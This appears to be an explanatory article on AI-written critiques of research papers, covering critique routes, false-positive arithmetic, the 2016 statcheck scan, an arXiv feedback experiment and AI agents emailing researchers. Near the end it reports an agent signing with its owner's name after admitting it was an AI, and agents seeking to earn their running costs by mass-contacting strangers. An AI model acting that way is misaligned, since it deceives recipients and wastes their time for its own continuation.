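# AI-generated critiques of scientific papers sent at scale: the burden on researchers and the limits on nuisance

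## How published papers are criticised, and what cheap AI critiques change

An AI critique criticises a scientific paper and is written entirely or mostly by a language model or an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model that carries out many steps on its own, such as fetching papers, running code and sending messages. These systems can read a published paper and list its apparent errors for a few dollars or less. Some of the errors are real and some are not, and usually only someone who knows the field can tell which. Journals and universities designed their procedures for handling criticism when every criticism took somebody hours or days to write.

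Most papers go through peer review before a journal publishes them. An editor either rejects the manuscript or sends it to a few researchers in the same field, then uses their reports to decide whether to accept it, ask for changes or reject it. Journals seldom pay these reviewers, who fit the work around their own research. Many authors also post their papers online as preprints before any review. Peer review misses many errors. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models locate errors in papers, cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended acceptance. Reviewers are also scarce. Michael A. Bruno, in *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review, or Will it Only Make Things Worse?*, writes that the number of indexed papers grew 47% between 2016 and 2022 while the pool of reviewers shrank.

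Other researchers therefore have to catch some errors after publication. This post-publication criticism can reach an author in several ways.

### The routes of criticism

The simplest way to criticise a published paper is to email its author, and nobody screens the email. Estomatología's *Corresponding author*, a page of author instructions from a Colombian dentistry journal, repeats a common recommendation that the author named as the paper's contact should stay available after publication to respond to critiques. There is no penalty for ignoring a private email, though, so an author can delete it.

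A letter to the editor is a short comment in a journal, usually the one that published the paper. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined the policies of 330 leading journals and found that 207 (63%) accepted some form of criticism of their papers. Editors mostly screen letters themselves; only 20% of the letter formats came with a stated provision for outside peer review. Limits on length and timing could be severe. *The New England Journal of Medicine* allowed 175 words within three weeks of publication, and *The Lancet* 250 words within two weeks. Authors have a firmer duty to answer letters than emails. According to *Correspondence*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), authors have a responsibility to respond to substantial criticisms, and editors should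 ask them to.

A formal comment is a longer criticism that a journal reviews and links to the original paper; *Nature* calls its version Matters Arising. *Handling of post-publication critiques* (2021), from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers, sets out the usual steps. The editor asks the critic for evidence and rejects the critique if the point is trivial or wrong. If the point is valid, the editor may have the paper corrected, or may send the critique to the original authors with a deadline for a reply. If they don't reply, under COPE's flowchart the journal publishes the critique anyway and can add a note explaining why there is no response.

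Few papers attract criticism of this kind. Hardwicke and colleagues sampled 2,066 research articles from the journals that accepted critiques and found that 39 of them (1.9%) had at least one, for a total of 58 critiques. Authors replied to 44 of these and maintained in 41 of the replies that their core claims stood. Two critiques led to a correction.

PubPeer is a website where anyone can comment on a published paper, even anonymously. Its moderators check that comments are factual, polite and verifiable from public information, but do not review the science. These checks can take up to a week for anonymous comments. Moderators also reject obviously erroneous comments, which PubPeer acknowledges in its *Frequently asked questions* is potentially arbitrary because it depends on what the moderators know. The site alerts authors and encourages them to reply, but they don't have to. An abstract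 from the Peer Review Congress describes one sample of articles in which authors had answered PubPeer comments on only 4% of the papers, and the journals' editors did not know the comments existed.

A reader can also complain to the journal and ask for a correction or retraction. COPE's *Is there a time limit for submitting a critique* notes that concerns about an article's integrity may arrive at any time. The editor screens the complaint and decides whether the paper is reliable. The authors' university decides whether they meant to deceive, as COPE's executive officer explains in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026).

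Universities have the least freedom to ignore what they receive. In the United States, a federal rule covers misconduct allegations about research with Public Health Service funding. The rule's text, in eCFR's *Responsibilities of Institutions*, requires an official to promptly assess whether each allegation concerns misconduct, falls under the rule, and is "sufficiently credible and specific" to point to evidence. If an allegation passes, the university must secure the research records and open an inquiry, normally lasting up to 90 days, which can lead to an investigation of up to 180 days. If the allegation fails, the official must still keep a record detailed enough for the government to review the dismissal. Most AI critiques allege mistakes, not fraud, and would stop at the assessment. But language models can easily produce specific-sounding detail, so the test may screen out less than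 it used to.

In a public audit, somebody searches a set of papers for errors and publishes the results. Only the auditor screens the findings before publication, and no rule obliges the authors to answer, though the results may name them. In an AI audit, such as *To Err Is Human* (2025), AI does the searching. One language model looked for objective mistakes in published machine-learning papers, and another checked its findings to remove false ones.

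### The cost of sending and the cost of checking

Until recently, a person who wanted to challenge a paper had to read it, follow the method and often redo a calculation. That effort put off many people with a weak case, and AI removes most of it. heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, an article about error-checking projects, gives a cost of 15 cents to several US dollars per paper with models such as OpenAI's o1, now several generations old. At 15 cents each, checking 10,000 papers costs $1,500.

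The expert time needed to decide whether a criticism is right has not fallen as much as the effort needed to produce one. An author has to find the passage, remember why the team made that choice, perhaps reopen old data and code, and then write an answer. An individual author usually has nobody to pass this work to, while large publishers have staff for some of it. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), from a publishers' trade association, says that some research integrity teams have grown from a handful of people to more than 100, mainly in response to organised fraud.

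Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, ran into the same imbalance when they set AI agents to work on problems in optimisation and physical science. The agents worked for a few weeks, and Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated that fully reviewing the output would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom. Of the respondents whose work AI speeds up, 46% spend over a quarter of the time they save checking what it produced. These scientists check output they asked for, and can ask for less when they fall behind. With an unsolicited critique, which neither the author nor an editor requested, the sender pays for the AI run but a stranger has to check the result, so the sender has little reason to stop when the checking piles up. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism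 Design*, describe a similar problem in ordinary peer review, where reviewers' attention is limited and the people who use it up do not bear the burden.

AI can also help check critiques. A recipient can ask another model whether a criticism holds, and software may settle questions about a sum or a formal proof in minutes. How far this extends to other fields is unsettled. Gusev and Bernal Neira say researchers are still studying how much of review machines can take over and how often they make errors. Even when a tool confirms an error in a paper, someone still has to judge whether it changes the conclusion.

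### How many flags are real

How much checking a batch of critiques causes depends on the number of false positives (reported errors that are not errors), the precision (the share of reported errors that are real) and the base rate (the share of papers that contain the kind of error the system is looking for). Developers often report how many known errors a system catches, but that number alone does not give the precision. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best system caught 71, but did not measure false positives.

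The following numbers are invented. Suppose someone runs an AI system over 10,000 papers, of which 500 (5%) contain a serious error. The system correctly flags 300 (60%) of the flawed papers and wrongly flags 1,900 (20%) of the 9,500 sound ones. The sender emails all 2,200 groups of authors. Only 300 of the messages are right, a precision of about 14%.

If each message takes three hours to check, the recipients spend 6,600 hours in total, more than three years of full-time work for one person. That is 22 hours for each of the 300 real errors. Researchers whose papers are sound spend 5,700 of the 6,600 hours and learn only that their papers were fine.

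In general, with base rate *b*, share of flawed papers caught *s*, share of sound papers wrongly flagged *f*, and *c* hours per check:

precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

hours per real error = *c* / precision

The false-alarm rate *f* matters so much because it applies to the 9,500 sound papers, while *s* applies to only 500. In the table, the invented inputs change, but each check still takes three hours.

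| Invented case | True flags | False flags | Precision | Total hours | Hours per real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 300 | 1,900 | 14% | 6,600 | 22 |
| System catches every flawed paper | 500 | 1,900 | 21% | 7,200 | 14.4 |
| False-alarm rate falls to 2% | 300 | 190 | 61% | 1,470 | 4.9 |
| False-alarm rate 2%, base rate 1% | 60 | 198 | 23% | 774 | 12.9 |

Even if a system finds every error, its recipients spend 22 hours per real error when it also flags a fifth of the sound papers. Cutting false alarms to 2% reduces this to about five hours. Much of that saving is lost if the sender then moves to a literature where serious errors are rarer, as the last row shows.

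"False-alarm rate" can also mean either the share of reports that are wrong or the share of sound papers that are flagged. heise online reports a rate of around ten percent for the Black Spatula Project, an open effort to find errors in papers with language models. Under the first meaning, precision is 90% and checking takes a little over three hours per real error. Under the second, the invented example gives a precision of 24% and 12.5 hours per real error. Readers need to know which rate a developer has measured before comparing it with other figures.

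### Nuisance and scrutiny

Almost any criticism is unwelcome to the person who receives it, so annoyance is a poor test of nuisance. In Hardwicke and colleagues' sample, 41 author replies told critics that nothing had changed, but the study did not judge whether those replies were justified. Scrutiny differs from nuisance in whether the sender checked the claim before sending it, whether the point would matter if it were true, and who has to do the work of verifying it. A correct report of a serious error is scrutiny even if a stranger sends it uninvited in a batch of hundreds.

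US misconduct rules contain a version of the first test. According to the law firm Hinckley Allen's summary, *ORI Issues Final Revisions to 2005 PHS Research Misconduct Regulations*, a complainant acts in good faith only if they believe the allegation and a reasonable person with the same information could believe it too. Someone who forwards a model's output unread would probably struggle to meet that standard. Checking first also shifts work from the recipients to the sender. In the starting case above, a sender who checked all 2,200 flags and forwarded only the 300 real errors would leave the recipients with 900 hours of work instead of 6,600. Having to check the flags would also give the sender a strong reason to find a system with fewer false alarms.

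Whether a criticism matters is harder to settle, and AI can get this wrong even when its arithmetic is right. Jessica Hullman expects many, perhaps most, of the problems that good AI tools find to be real. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, she describes a trial on one of her own papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reran the analysis under many alternative statistical models and summarised the results by counting how often they were significant. Theorists warn against that summary because the alternative models are not a random sample of anything.

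Editors were receiving many weak complaints before AI wrote any. Gottesman-Davis, in *RII (Research Integrity Investigation)*, reports cases from the engineering publisher IEEE. One person repeatedly accused the same two authors. Of 23 complaints from 2024 and 2025, only one pointed to a possible breach of policy, and it led to a warning. Another complainant, who had been denied tenure, sent more than 60 plagiarism accusations against a single author over 12 years. But publishers that ignore anonymous tips can miss misconduct. In 2023, one such tip helped IEEE expose a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of papers.

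PubPeer holds that a critic's identity and motive do not matter as long as the criticism is sound and helps readers. That works well for a single comment that readers can weigh for themselves, but less well for a sender's 23rd complaint, when the record of the previous 22 is the easiest evidence for an editor to use. PubPeer's own rules partly allow for this, since moderators may limit campaigns that post general comments on many papers.

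Ignoring AI critiques can also do harm. In late 2024 news outlets warned that black plastic kitchen utensils contained worrying levels of flame retardants. Because of a calculation error, the underlying paper suggested that a key chemical exceeded the safe limit, when the true figure was a tenth of the limit, according to USAf's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025). Researchers soon showed that an AI model could have found the mistake in seconds. By then, as The Black Spatula Project recounts, many people had thrown their utensils away. Other errors last far longer, and Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents are now finding faults in papers that are decades old. In the invented example, 500 papers contain a serious error, and if every recipient deletes the email, all 500 stay uncorrected. Twenty-two hours is a short time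 to spend correcting a result that guides medical treatment or that other laboratories are building on, but a long time to spend on a mislabelled figure.

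## Automated statistics reports on 50,000 psychology papers, 2016

In August 2016, before language models could review a paper, thousands of psychologists received emails about an automated check of their published statistics. A program called statcheck had checked about 50,000 articles for one narrow kind of error, and anyone with statistical software could redo its arithmetic in a minute. The reports still set off a public dispute about false positives, reputations and wasted time. Several journals later added statcheck to their own procedures.

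### How statcheck works

Psychologists usually test a hypothesis by calculating a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below .05 counts as statistically significant. They calculate the p-value from a test statistic, such as *t*, and the degrees of freedom, which depend mostly on the sample size. Papers normally report all three, so a reader can recalculate the p-value and check that it matches the one reported.

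Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker began checking papers this way in 2011, according to Retraction Watch's *Making error detection easier* (2015). Michèle Nuijten, who was a student at the time, recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Integrity of Psychological Research* that they went through over a thousand p-values by hand, which was slow and error-prone. She and a friend, Sacha Epskamp, wrote statcheck to automate the work.

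*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes how the program checks an article. The program converts the article to plain text and searches it for results in the exact format that the American Psychological Association (APA) prescribes. It then recomputes each p-value, assuming a two-sided test, and compares it with the printed one, allowing for rounding. Any mismatch counts as an inconsistency, and a mismatch that puts the two values on opposite sides of .05 counts as a gross inconsistency.

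Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 2.20, p = .02, where 28 is the degrees of freedom. The two-sided p-value is about .036, so statcheck flags the result. But a researcher who predicted the direction of the effect in advance may have used a one-sided test, which halves the p-value to .018. That rounds to .02, so the reported value is correct. With its one-sided option switched on, statcheck accepts such a result if the words "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appear anywhere in the article, but still flags it if the author wrote only "we expected the treatment group to score higher".

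Corrected p-values cause a worse problem. A researcher who runs three tests may multiply each p-value by three, a Bonferroni correction, because running more tests raises the chance of a fluke. They then report the same *t* with p = .11. The program recomputes the p-value as .036 and reports a gross inconsistency, although the researcher has done nothing wrong.

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. Of the articles with results it could read, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross one. They also compared the program with an earlier hand check of 49 articles. Leaving aside a disagreement over whether "p = .000" is an error, statcheck flagged 45 results. About a quarter of these flags (11) were false, because they came from corrections for multiple testing that the hand check had taken into account. The estimated error rate was 5.8%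 with statcheck and 4.3% by hand. Chemical Processing quotes Nuijten as saying that the team never expected to match a manual search and wanted an unbiased tool for estimating how common errors were. The difference is tolerable in a rough estimate for a whole field, but a false flag does more harm in a report about one named paper.

### The scan and the emails

Chris Hartgerink, a PhD student at Tilburg University in the Netherlands who had helped develop statcheck, produced such reports in bulk. *688,112 Statistical Results* describes how he downloaded 167,318 psychology articles, the oldest from 1972, from four publishers. Two other publishers, Elsevier and Wiley, blocked his downloads. Statcheck found 688,112 readable results in 50,845 of the articles.

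Hartgerink generated a report for each of the 50,845 articles and posted the reports on PubPeer, a site for public comments on papers, to make possible errors easier to find. A sample report lists how many results statcheck read, how many might be wrong and how many of those possible errors might change statistical significance, along with the recomputed p-values. It ends by warning that the findings are not definitive and that someone needs to check them by hand. PubPeer emailed the authors, even when statcheck had found no errors in their articles.

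Some recipients were pleased. Jennifer Tackett, a psychology professor at Northwestern University, posted her clean report on Twitter and asked whether she could frame it, Motherboard reported. Another researcher compared statcheck to plagiarism software and wrote "I hate it!" Hartgerink told Motherboard that nothing prevented a weekly scan of new papers.

### Objections and replies

Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford psychologist who generally supported efforts to make research more reproducible, objected to the emails. In Retraction Watch's *Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries*, she describes her irritation at learning that PubPeer was discussing one of her papers and then finding a comment that it contained zero errors. Hartgerink replied that reviewers too often only question papers after publication, and that endorsing sound ones is also valuable.

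However, a report that finds no errors is only weak evidence that a paper's statistics are sound. According to an estimate on statcheck's website, the program detects about 60% of the significance tests in typical psychology journals. It usually misses results in tables, and a semicolon in place of a comma is enough to make it miss a result. It also doesn't check whether the researchers chose the right test. Tens of thousands of people still had an email to open. If each of the 50,845 reports took one author five minutes to read, the reading alone took more than 4,200 hours.

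Bishop's second complaint was about accuracy. Statcheck had flagged two results in another of her papers. The paper did need fixing, because a number was missing from the printed degrees of freedom, but the p-values appeared to be right. She said she could accept the process if the program were right 99% of the time, but would be "really unhappy" at 90%, because many people would be checking their papers because of a poor test. She wanted somebody to check a sample of the flags by hand, and thought the project should focus on errors that changed a paper's conclusions.

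The following year, Nuijten's team published a more detailed test, *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), which gives an overall accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings. Accuracy includes the correct results that statcheck rightly leaves alone, and most results are correct, so these figures are less close to what Bishop had asked for than they sound. The study also found that statcheck cleared 96% to 100% of consistent results. If nine in ten of Hartgerink's 688,112 results were consistent, then at 96% statcheck would wrongly flag about 25,000 of them, and more than a quarter of all its flags would be false even if it caught every real inconsistency. At 100% there would be no false flags, so their number depends heavily on the settings and on which papers the program reads.

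Thomas Schmidt, an experimental psychologist at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, had two papers that received statcheck reports with multiple flags. In a comment under Retraction Watch's article, he wrote that almost all of the flags came from p-values with a Huynh-Feldt correction, which researchers use when they measure the same people repeatedly. Papers customarily print the corrected p-value next to the uncorrected degrees of freedom, so the numbers do not match. Two or three flags might have been genuine mistakes, but one of the reports seemed to consist entirely of false alarms. Schmidt added that statcheck was in effect flagging papers that made a necessary correction and clearing papers that omitted it.

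Schmidt's *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) develops the argument. A postscript to its final version, from November 2017, gives the program's precision as 60.4%, based on 29 correct flags and 19 false alarms. The sample is small, but precision is closer to what Bishop was asking about than overall accuracy is.

The statcheck team originally thought that statistical corrections were too rare to matter. In 2015 Nuijten and colleagues found the word "Bonferroni" in only 96 of their 30,717 articles and "Huynh-Feldt" in nine. In the 2017 validity study, the team conceded that corrections were more common than this, but maintained that they did not explain the high rate of inconsistencies across psychology. The estimate for the whole field could be sound even if the reports falsely accuse a researcher who routinely uses Huynh-Feldt corrections of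 many errors.

The executive board of the German Psychological Society joined the dispute on 20 October 2016 with *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors and publishes the results* (2016). It reports that many researchers were worried because the screening had happened without their knowledge, they could not verify the results, and they had no chance to comment before the reports went up. Incorrect PubPeer entries were also hard to remove, and removal came too late to prevent damage to a reputation. The board wanted authors to see alleged errors before publication and false positives to be removed at once. It said nobody should use statcheck for public postings, or even in scientific articles, until its error rate was known.

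The five statcheck authors, Hartgerink among them, replied on 25 October in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016). They pointed out that the PubPeer posting was Hartgerink's independent project and that they had already measured the program's error rates against manual checks. They argued that no diagnostic tool is 100% accurate and that scientists have an obligation to correct errors anyway. Their best argument for posting in public was that team members had previously written privately to authors about errors, and those letters had not led to a single documented correction.

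Hartgerink (2016) answered the three worries directly in a second letter to the board two days later: PubPeer notified authors by email, authors could best verify a flag because they could go back to the raw data, and they could comment on the report, "albeit after its appearance on PubPeer". In the last answer, Hartgerink conceded the board's main objection. The second answer is true but leaves the checking to the authors, some of whom would have had to find data from decades earlier. Hartgerink also gave an example of the system working. After one paper was flagged, its authors discovered that they had misreported their degrees of freedom and made a typing error, and one of them called the report a "great service".

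The letter also announced a rescan of all the articles with a newer version of statcheck. The old version had misidentified one type of *t* result as a chi-square test in 151 of the 50,845 papers, and Hartgerink promised new reports to correct these false positives. Unlike that bug, the problem with corrected p-values has no clean fix, because the program cannot reliably detect that an author applied a correction. Schmidt complained that wrong entries remained.

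### The same program inside journals

Nuijten was already talking to editors about using statcheck before publication when the PubPeer reports appeared. At the start of 2017, PsychOpen (2017), a European publishing platform for psychology, began running it on every accepted article and asking authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication. PsychOpen acknowledged in its announcement that some authors had felt denounced by the PubPeer reports. Nuijten (2018) reported in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* that by February 2018 two leading psychology journals had made the program a standard part of peer review. Authors can also upload a manuscript to the statcheck website, which does not keep the file or the results.

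Nuijten later studied whether this reduced errors. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) covers more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistical results. It compares two journals before and after they adopted the program, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that did not, since reporting might have been improving everywhere. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck, and so did the more serious ones, in which the reported and recalculated p-values fall on opposite sides of .05.

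The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards, but they could not assign journals at random. Editors who adopt an error checker may also be tightening other standards, and with only two journals on each side it is hard to separate the effects. The researchers call their support for the tool preliminary. They also measured whether the printed numbers were consistent with each other, which is narrower than whether they were correct. A flag shows that three numbers do not fit together but not which one is wrong, so a hurried author could clear it by changing the wrong number.

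Some researchers think journals should not rely on the program at all. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short strings and found that it overlooked many common ways of writing a result. In one trial with 52 made-up statistics, each labelled with a different upper- or lower-case letter, it treated 43 as chi-square tests. Few papers would contain most of those labels, but it made the same mistake with R², a common measure of how well a model fits. Missed errors are a weakness if editors take a clean result as proof. They harm authors less than false flags do, since they leave a paper no worse off than before the check.

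False flags also do much less harm when a journal checks a manuscript before publication. If statcheck flags t(28) = 2.20, p = .02, the author can explain to the editor that the test was one-sided and add the word to the text. Only a few people ever know about the flag. On PubPeer, the author has to defend a finished paper in public, and the entry stays up next to the reply. A real error is also easier to fix before publication, because the author can change a number instead of asking the journal for a formal correction.

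Authors may also have had less choice about accepting the check, because a journal can make it a condition of publication. Editors and publishers decided to adopt statcheck, so its spread is weak evidence of how authors felt about it.

Checking manuscripts also doesn't help with papers already in print, which Hartgerink wanted to reach. There were less intrusive ways to reach them. One commenter under Retraction Watch's article suggested starting with 1,000 papers, posting only the reports with errors, and quadrupling the number each round to catch rare bugs early. The chi-square bug affected 151 of the 50,845 papers, so it would have appeared about three times in the first round. Bishop's proposal to focus on errors that change conclusions would have cut the volume further. If gross inconsistencies were as common as in the 2015 study, about 6,600 papers would have received a report instead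 of 50,845. Checking those reports by hand at ten minutes each would have taken around 1,100 hours, and Hartgerink's project had no funding.

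## Unsolicited AI feedback emailed to researchers

Statcheck could only redo arithmetic, but by early 2024 a language model could read a whole preprint and comment on its argument, evaluation and title. That summer a team from Northwestern, Stanford and Cornell universities emailed such comments on more than 15,000 preprints to their authors, who had not asked for them. The team picked the papers at random and sent nothing about a similar number of others, so it could measure the effects of the emails, which nobody could do with the statcheck reports.

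### The preprint experiment

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, started with 34,340 papers first posted on arXiv, a large preprint server, between January and June 2024. Within each of 150 fields, they randomly assigned papers to a treatment or a control group. They excluded from the analysis 3,320 papers whose authors had posted a new version before the emails went out. This left 31,020 papers by 45,466 authors, with 15,542 papers in the treatment group and 15,478 in the control group.

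A language model reviewed each paper in the treatment group, suggested other titles and checked the grammar. One to five months after posting their paper, the authors received an email with a private link to a web page of comments. Authors in the control group received nothing.

The team counted the new versions that authors posted on arXiv over the following month. Treated papers averaged 0.044 revisions and control papers 0.039. The difference of 0.005 is statistically significant (p < .05), and the team reported it as a 12.55% relative increase.

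An average of 0.005 extra revisions per paper across 15,542 papers comes to about 78 extra revisions, or one for every 200 papers. If half of the 45,466 authors were in the treatment group, the team emailed around 22,700 people, nearly 300 for each extra revision. A rough calculation from the two averages, treating revisions as independent events, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 150 extra revisions.

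Wang and colleagues point out that many recipients may never have opened the email, so the effect on those who read the comments was probably larger. People who deleted the email unread also lost very little time. The most useful figure would be the number of extra revisions per author who read the comments, but the main article doesn't include the number of people who opened the page.

A revision also may not improve a paper, since an author could post a new version to satisfy a mistaken comment, and the article does not report whether the revised papers were better. The team used software to compare old and new versions and found little difference between the groups in surface edits. Treated authors made somewhat more substantive changes, for example about ethics or novelty, but the article calls this increase only "directional", meaning that it was in the expected direction but lacked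 firm statistical support.

### Comments or a reminder?

Because the control group received no email, the experiment can't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of being contacted. An email about a preprint might remind its author to upload corrections they had already made, which would increase revisions even if the comments were useless.

Wang and colleagues considered sending the control group a mass email without any feedback, but they argue that recipients might have dismissed it as spam, which would have made it a poor comparison. The team could instead have sent a placebo email with the same greeting and a link to a general checklist for revising a preprint. A difference between the groups would then have shown what comments on the specific paper added.

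They also argue that recipients must have engaged with the comments, because the emails changed their later behavior. Among people whose earlier papers showed little sign of AI-written text, a detector estimated the AI-written share of later abstracts at 15.0% for those who were emailed and 14.2% for controls. This suggests that some recipients noticed that AI could help with papers. It is much weaker evidence that the advice was good, since an advertisement for a chatbot might have had the same effect.

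### Who responded

The team also grouped the papers in four different ways. Each time, the effect was significant only in the group that was less established or further from the English-speaking world. The *h*-index in the table measures an author's record. An *h*-index of 10 means the author has ten papers with at least ten citations each.

| Split | Group with a significant effect | Rise in revisions | p-value in the other group |
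|---|---|---|---|
| Language | No contacted author in a country where English is an official language | 19.9% | .98 |
| References in the paper | Fewer | 26.4% | .63 |
| Authors' *h*-index | Lower | 20.2% | .31 |
| Authors' career length | Shorter | 18.9% | .28 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that AI feedback could act as an equaliser, helping most where authors have little access to criticism. The idea is plausible, but the table doesn't establish it. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when both groups respond in the same way, especially if one group is smaller or its results are noisier. Showing that the groups differ requires an interaction test, which tests the difference between their effects. The main article gives a separate p-value for each group but no interaction tests.

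Judging by the published numbers, even the language gap might not pass such a test. The effect outside English-speaking countries was 0.007 revisions per paper, with a p-value between .01 and .05, so the estimate was about 2.0 to 2.6 times its standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty). The standard error of a difference between two equally precise estimates is about 1.4 times larger. If the estimate for the other group was exactly zero and equally precise, the gap would be only 1.4 to 1.8 standard errors wide, with a p-value of roughly .07 to .17. The two estimates may not have been equally precise, so this is only a guide.

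The four similar patterns also provide less support than four independent results would, because the splits overlap. People with short careers, for example, usually have a low *h*-index too. The language split is a crude measure of access to criticism, because a single contacted author in Nigeria, where English is the official language, was enough to put a paper in the English-speaking group.

### The cost to recipients

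The main article has no figures for how long authors spent on the comments, how many were annoyed or how much of the advice was wrong. It mentions that participants described the feedback as clear and useful, but people who reply to such an email are unlikely to be typical of all recipients. Without those figures, nobody can say whether the extra revisions were worth the trouble. If the 22,700 recipients spent an average of five minutes each, they spent about 1,900 hours in total, or 24 hours per extra revision. At 30 seconds each, the figure would be less than two and a half hours per extra revision.

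In *Unsolicited feedback on your research from the LLMs at large*, Jessica Hullman, the Northwestern researcher who later tried Claude Code on one of her own papers, described getting such an email in August 2024 and published its text. It almost certainly came from the experiment, since it named the same three universities and linked to a page at Northwestern's business school, where two of the study's authors work. The email concerned her preprint about exploring data under differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting the people in a dataset.

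Hullman found many of the suggestions reasonable but general. Most were for more detail, such as repeated definitions or further evaluations, and some would have required another conference-length paper. According to one comment, the criteria in the user study "lack depth", although the paper had defined them with a formal decision-theoretic framework. The larger problem was that the feedback didn't account for the circumstances in which she had written the paper. The conference allowed 15 pages including references and appendices, and its audience already knew the basic terms. She wished the senders hadn't wasted resources, including her reading time, on the feedback, and thought the tool would suit students who were still drafting.

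Wrong advice like the remark about the user study is fairly easy to count. Advice that is sensible in general but useless for a particular paper is harder to classify, and it still takes an author's time. Commenters on Hullman's post disagreed even about the grammar check. One wrote that the model had correctly found many run-on sentences. Another replied that most of these were long but grammatical, and the point was conceded in a further comment.

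The email told Hullman that the team had "followed your work closely" and wanted to support researchers. It did not mention an experiment, so she could not have known that someone would count her revisions. One commenter searched public code for a phrase from the feedback and named five of the study's seven eventual authors. Northwestern's ethics board had reviewed and approved the study, though another commenter suspected that the senders had never consulted one. It is unclear from the main article whether the researchers being studied consented or whether the board waived consent.

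Asking authors for consent first could have skewed the experiment, because those who knew about it might have behaved differently and those who agreed to take part would have been unusually keen on AI. Telling everyone afterwards would have avoided both problems, but the main article doesn't mention doing so.

In an earlier study, several members of the team had asked researchers before sending them feedback. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?*, emailed preprint authors an invitation, and 308 researchers agreed to take part. They each uploaded a paper of their own, received comments from OpenAI's GPT-4 and filled in a survey. Of the volunteers, 57.4% found the feedback helpful or very helpful, and 82.4% found it more useful than the comments of at least some human reviewers. The invitation was also unsolicited, but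 recipients could decline it after reading two sentences. We can infer little from these satisfaction rates about the recipients of the later emails, because the volunteers wanted comments and chose which paper to submit.

### Agents that contact researchers on their own

In the preprint experiment, people decided whom to email and why. By 2026, researchers and writers were also getting emails from AI agents whose owners had apparently not chosen the recipients. One agent, Wren, emailed the science writer John Horgan about a disputed *Nature* paper. Horgan reproduces the exchange in *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life* (2026).

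The 2023 paper found that science was becoming less disruptive, meaning that new work less often displaced the work before it. Horgan had written a column about it. In August 2026 *Nature* published a formal comment from critics and a reply from the original authors, and Wren summarised both. The critics said that a large part of the decline came from works with missing references, because a work without references can get the highest possible disruption score. The authors replied that the decline was still there in the critics' own data, about a fifth of which was not research and included the *Captain Underpants* children's books.

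Wren disclosed that it was an AI agent and that it had read only the parts of the two articles outside the paywall. It declined to judge who was right and offered to write a longer brief on the dispute for $30.

The feedback summarized other people's criticism, and Horgan had already heard about the dispute from one of the paper's authors. The closest it came to an original finding was a possible discrepancy over how much of the decline came from data errors. A news note on phys.org gave the share as 93% in the largest dataset, while the abstract in *Nature* gave it only as "a part". The two statements may not conflict, since 93% is a part, and Horgan would have needed the full text to find out.

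When Horgan asked who would get the $30, Wren replied that the money would pay for the computing that kept it running. Wren's platform, iLands, lets people set up agents that try to earn their own running costs. Such an agent has a reason to contact many strangers and, if it sells error checks, to make errors sound serious, though Wren's email was restrained. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists other iLands offers, including a $20 fact-check of an article and a report of small problems in out-of-print maps.

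Another iLands agent sent something closer to a real critique. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes an email arguing that Caveat, a self-hosted publishing tool, was positioned against the wrong competitor. The agent then offered to turn the point into a paid memo. The criticism was specific and unrequested, but it was about a product rather than a paper, and whether it was right was a matter of business judgement.

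Agents have also disputed claims about science without asking for money. In May 2026, Nicola Jones, a journalist who writes a *Nature* newsletter on AI, noticed that a reader called Hector was sending long replies within seconds of each issue. In one reply, recounted in *My bot pen pal* (Jones, 2026), the sender questioned a prominent researcher's statement that language models are "intrinsically unsafe" and argued that the problem lay partly in how people deploy them. After Jones remarked on the sender's speed, the agent admitted in its next message that it was an AI, but it kept signing as Hector, its owner's name, until she objected.

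More often, agents cited a paper to start a conversation. In February 2026, one emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who had recently published on AI and consciousness, to say his work addressed questions it actually faced. According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, a Stanford student had built the agent in 306 lines of code and told it to decide for itself what it wanted to do. Shevlin replied, but the agent failed to read his answer. Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario* describes a similar email in which an agent offered the AI researcher Cameron Berg its own perspective as material for his research.

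It is often hard to tell how far an agent acted alone. The security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from self-described autonomous agents. One reported which barriers had kept the agent off various websites, and the other surveyed anti-bot traps in sign-up forms. Both offered new findings with supporting data, and neither criticised his work. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an agent, Schneier answered "Possibly" in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* and added that both emails read like AI.

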